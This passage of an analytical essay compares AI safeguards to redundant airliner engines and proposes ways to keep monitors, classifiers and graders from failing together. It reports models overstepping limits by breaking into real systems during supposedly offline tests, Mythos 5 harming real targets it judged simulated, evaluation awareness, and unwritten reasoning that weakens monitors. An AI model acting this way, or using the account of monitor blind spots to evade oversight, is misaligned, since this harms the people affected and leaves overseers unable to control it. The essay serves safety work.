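A developer that knows what its assistant, monitor, classifier and grader have in common can try to keep them from failing together, as an airline would with its engines. It can update them at different times, build them from different materials, record what went into each, test them with known faults, and treat a miss by one as a possible fault in all of them.

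### Changing one safeguard at a time

Suppose the developer rewrites its policy to cover carers who steal from relatives. It could retrain all four safeguards on the new policy in one update, or it could stagger the updates by retraining the classifier first and leaving the old monitor in place for a while. If the new policy accidentally permits something that the old one prohibited, the old monitor can still catch it.

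The delay helps only if somebody can tell how well the new classifier works. An engine without seals runs low on oil within the hour, but a classifier gives no sign that it has let a harmful answer through. The developer could keep the old classifier running in the background and have people read the conversations on which the two versions disagree. The developer also needs enough traffic to detect a fault. If a new fault affects one harmful request in 1,000, about 3,000 harmful requests have to arrive before there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

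Traditional safety engineering is a poor model for maintaining AI safeguards. McDermid and colleagues note that it has concentrated on the decision to put a system into service and given later updates less scrutiny. AI developers update their systems much faster, and any update can introduce the same mistake into every safeguard.

Staggering also doesn't fix older faults. The engine a mechanic leaves alone has a record of running well, but an untouched monitor may have been missing the same cases since its first day.

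In a sense, Anthropic staggered its models when it used Claude Opus 4.6 to monitor the newer Mythos Preview, but the error in its reward code had affected the training of both. An older monitor may also struggle to follow a newer model. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

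### Using a different model, method or team

An airline can assign a different technician to each engine, and a developer can likewise build each safeguard from a different base model, but developers often don't do this. They typically have one advanced AI agent review the actions and written reasoning of another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Companies often build these monitors from their own internal models, and the monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside the companies, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). One practical reason for using internal models is that using a competitor's model could mean sending the competitor unreleased code.

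Buying a monitor from another company might help less than expected, because models from different companies shared almost as many errors in Kohli's panel as models from the same company. Safeguards that use different methods may be less likely to fail together. For example, Yang's text-pattern rules and the AI judges missed largely different actions.

White-box monitoring is another such method. It inspects a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, while an ordinary monitor reads only what the model writes. Anthropic wants it because reading the text may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. But Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary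 line of defence, so for now they can only supplement monitors that read text.

Even these tools can have something in common with the model they inspect. When Anthropic used them to audit Mythos 5.2, a judge model scored their output, and that judge may have come from the same pipeline as Mythos 5.2.

The developer can also vary the people and the data. One group might write the harmful requests for the monitor and another those for the classifier, with neither seeing the other's work. VentureBeat describes a similar exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and quotes Anthropic's view that no single team can explore all the useful tests.

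### Outside evaluators and the second mechanic

In 2026, two companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

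In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce also says, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but considers the promise unmet.

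| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Four months; Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
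| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The second mechanic on Flight 855 worked with the same parts, assumptions and leak test as his colleague. An outside evaluator can likewise depend on the developer's information, assumptions and tests.

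Limited information was the main weakness of an earlier review by METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only the developer's report can find a bad argument in it much more easily than a missing fact. The report they reviewed, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also contains a review by Claude, a checker from the same pipeline. METR's new access should help its staff a great deal in finding missing facts, because they can look for evidence themselves.

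Shared assumptions are harder to remove. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites this to argue that METR is not independent enough, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. That criticism mostly concerns whether METR would report bad news. However honest they are, people who learned the same methods together may also fail to check for the same problems.

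An evaluator can also be a shared element across companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A gap in METR's method could cause it to miss the same danger at all four.

Tests may be the most important thing that developers and evaluators share. If a model can tell it is being tested, it may behave differently, and a second tester with a similar test will get the same misleading result. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

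A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act on the suspicion. Anthropic used a stricter measure, counting a transcript only if the model's activations link its awareness of a test to a choice it made. Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does little to estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

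A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI later replicated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Believing it was in a test seems to have made the model more likely to cause harm.

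Newer models did better in later investigations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement, so having a second investigator did not settle the question.

Evaluators can avoid the shared blind spot by using evidence from outside staged tests. Some work inside OpenAI uses such evidence. METR will sample records of a real training run, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers whether models try to subvert their controls during ordinary internal use. An evaluator who reads such records is much less like the second mechanic than an evaluator who repeats the developer's tests.

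### Recording where data and models came from

Controlling parts in AI development means recording who or what wrote each data set, which model labelled or filtered it, and which safeguards were trained on it. The developer needs similar records for base models, scoring models and code. If somebody finds a batch of bad labels, the developer can then list every safeguard that used it.

Companies keep at least some of these records. In a description of Apollo's pilot quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI promises Apollo access to relevant training data, training checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and records of interventions during training. Apollo will use them to judge whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their controls. It is unclear whether the records are complete enough to trace one faulty input through every safeguard.

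A search at Anthropic shows how an incident can be missed. In July 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. It found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an AI agent had searched for the transcripts to scan and missed a further set. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

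Useful records have to come from what actually happened, such as logs of network traffic. A list of how each test was supposed to run would not have helped, because all four tests were supposed to run offline. Eastern's signed work cards had the same defect, because they recorded new seals that nobody had fitted. It also helps to know the supplier, since the same outside partner had built all four tests and its other tests were an obvious place to look for more cases.

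Records do not separate anything by themselves. They show the developer which safeguards to separate, and which ones to check when something goes wrong.

### Testing with known faults

A developer can test a safeguard on harmful cases that it should catch, just as an airline can test a leak check on an engine without seals. Developers already test monitors this way, using invented records of an AI agent causing harm.

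The result depends heavily on who or what invents the cases. In UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. A developer who tested only with the attacks that are easiest to catch would underestimate the monitor's miss rate against the hardest ones by a factor of about 100. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that invented attacks resemble real ones.

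People who did not build the safeguard should therefore supply some of the cases. METR, for example, attacked Anthropic's monitoring and gave the company a 26-page report. METR (2026) considers such exercises valuable for finding weaknesses. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways past its classifiers. It has built an automated system to look for them too, and compared the system's results with what outsiders found in its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists as complete the goal of matching or beating the outsiders.

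That goal concerned the two sets of findings as a whole. To decide whether it still needs outsiders, Anthropic would also have to count the gaps they found that its own system missed. An automated system could find more gaps in total and still miss a type that people find easily.

Developers should be especially careful when a model helps build its own tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems that evaluated those models. An honest mistake could affect both the model and the test, and a model with bad intentions could sabotage the test.

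Known incidents can also serve as seeds. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but a search that missed half of such incidents would still do so one time in 16. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models.

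A developer should give every seeded case to all its safeguards and count the cases that they miss together. Suppose two safeguards each miss 5% of 1,000 cases. If their misses are independent, 2 or 3 cases should get past both. If a fifth of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause, about 12 should. An afternoon of testing can reveal this difference, which an airline could not measure from decades of engine shutdowns. But the count covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include.

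### Treating one miss as a warning about the rest

If the monitor misses a harmful answer but the classifier blocks it, no harm follows, as when an L-1011 lost one engine and landed on the other two. Eastern blamed the mechanic and didn't look for a wider cause. A developer can do better by testing every other safeguard with the same request and variations on it. If several fail, the developer should look for the cause in the steps they share, and fix that as well as the monitor.

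The organisations involved in the incidents of 2026 mostly took a broad view of them. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Before resuming, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, rather than solely to a wrongly configured connection.

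Anthropic had described both faults in documents published with earlier models. Like Eastern, it had warnings before the incidents, but Anthropic had at least recognised a pattern in its models' behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failings in models from other companies, so a developer may need to look beyond its own pipeline for the cause. They also advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think nothing was real. Otherwise, evaluators could easily explain away each case separately.

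### When separation makes safeguards weaker

The beta factor formula shows how much separation can achieve if q stands for the share of harmful requests that one safeguard misses.

Suppose three safeguards each miss 5%. If the misses are independent, 0.05³ or 0.0125% of harmful requests get past all three. If a fifth of the misses are shared:

0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)³ ≈ 0.01006, or about 1%

Out of 100,000 harmful requests, about 1,000 get through instead of 12 or 13. A fourth safeguard that shared this cause of failure would stop only about six more.

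These figures appear to strongly favor separation, but two separate pipelines may each be worse than a single shared one. A company that builds both safeguards from one pipeline can put its best model, its best data and all its staff into it. The table compares some possible pairs.

| Pair of safeguards | Each misses | Fraction of misses shared | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pipeline | 2% and 2% | 20% | 0.43% |
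| Two pipelines | 5% and 5% | None | 0.25% |
| Two weaker pipelines | 8% and 8% | None | 0.64% |
| Two pipelines with a little in common | 5% and 5% | 5% | 0.48% |
| The best safeguard and a weak independent one | 2% and 8% | None | 0.16% |

Two separate pipelines outperform the single one only if each safeguard misses less than about 6.5%. This threshold assumes that their misses are completely independent, which is unlikely. If each misses 5%, the advantage disappears once they share more than about 4% of their misses.

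The last row suggests that it is better to keep the best safeguard as it is and add one from a different pipeline. If the two safeguards fail independently, the added one can miss up to 21% of harmful requests and the pair will still outperform two good safeguards from one pipeline. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail in different ways from existing ones, even if the new techniques fail more often.

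### Objections to the comparison with engines

Attackers deliberately search for requests that get past every safeguard, whereas a missing engine seal is an accident. If 1% of requests get past all three safeguards, an attacker who tried 100 random ones would have about a 63% chance of success, compared with about 1% if the safeguards' misses were independent. Real attackers would do better because they learn from each attempt. They can also combine several tricks in one request, each aimed at a different safeguard, so safeguards that fail independently on ordinary requests may fail together under attack.

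Developers should not use miss rates from ordinary requests to estimate the risk from attackers. They need to have skilled people or AI systems attack all the safeguards at once and adapt as they go. Keeping the safeguards separate still helps, because an attacker then has to find several gaps instead of one. A model that tries to escape its controls is also an attacker, and if it shares a pipeline with its monitor, it may be unusually good at predicting what the monitor will miss.

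The comparison is also weak where it relies on failures showing symptoms, because a safeguard may fail without leaving a trace. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January 2026 break-in. Staggering maintenance is therefore less useful for AI safeguards than for engines, and seeded tests and random checks by people are much more important.

Redundant engines are identical, whereas a classifier and a monitor do different jobs. Giving safeguards different jobs protects mainly against common mode failures. McDermid and colleagues describe these as systems failing in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software, and note that a common cause can also make systems fail in different ways. For example, a gap in the written policy could still lead the assistant to give a harmful answer, the classifier to pass it and the grader to rate it highly.

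One safeguard may also be unable to replace another because they do different jobs. A grader that scores tests before release cannot stop a harmful answer afterwards. If only two of a developer's four safeguards could block a particular request, the developer should count only those two in the calculation.

Developers also have few alternatives to choose from, because few companies can train a leading base model. But the last row of the table shows that a partner can be much weaker than the main safeguard. It could be a small model, a set of fixed rules or a limit on the AI system's permissions. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve in case conditions change. For example, a developer whose models began to resist shutdown could switch to a training method less likely to cause this.

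Finally, a single pipeline lets a developer correct every safeguard at once. If the policy omits a type of fraud, one change can fix all four safeguards, whereas separate pipelines need several changes and somebody may forget one. In an emergency, such as an attack that is already spreading, speed may matter more than separation. When airlines cannot avoid working on both engines in one visit, the US rule requires a test before the aircraft depends on the work. A developer could similarly send an urgent fix to every safeguard, test the result with seeded cases from outside the pipeline, and keep the old versions ready in case the fix is faulty.
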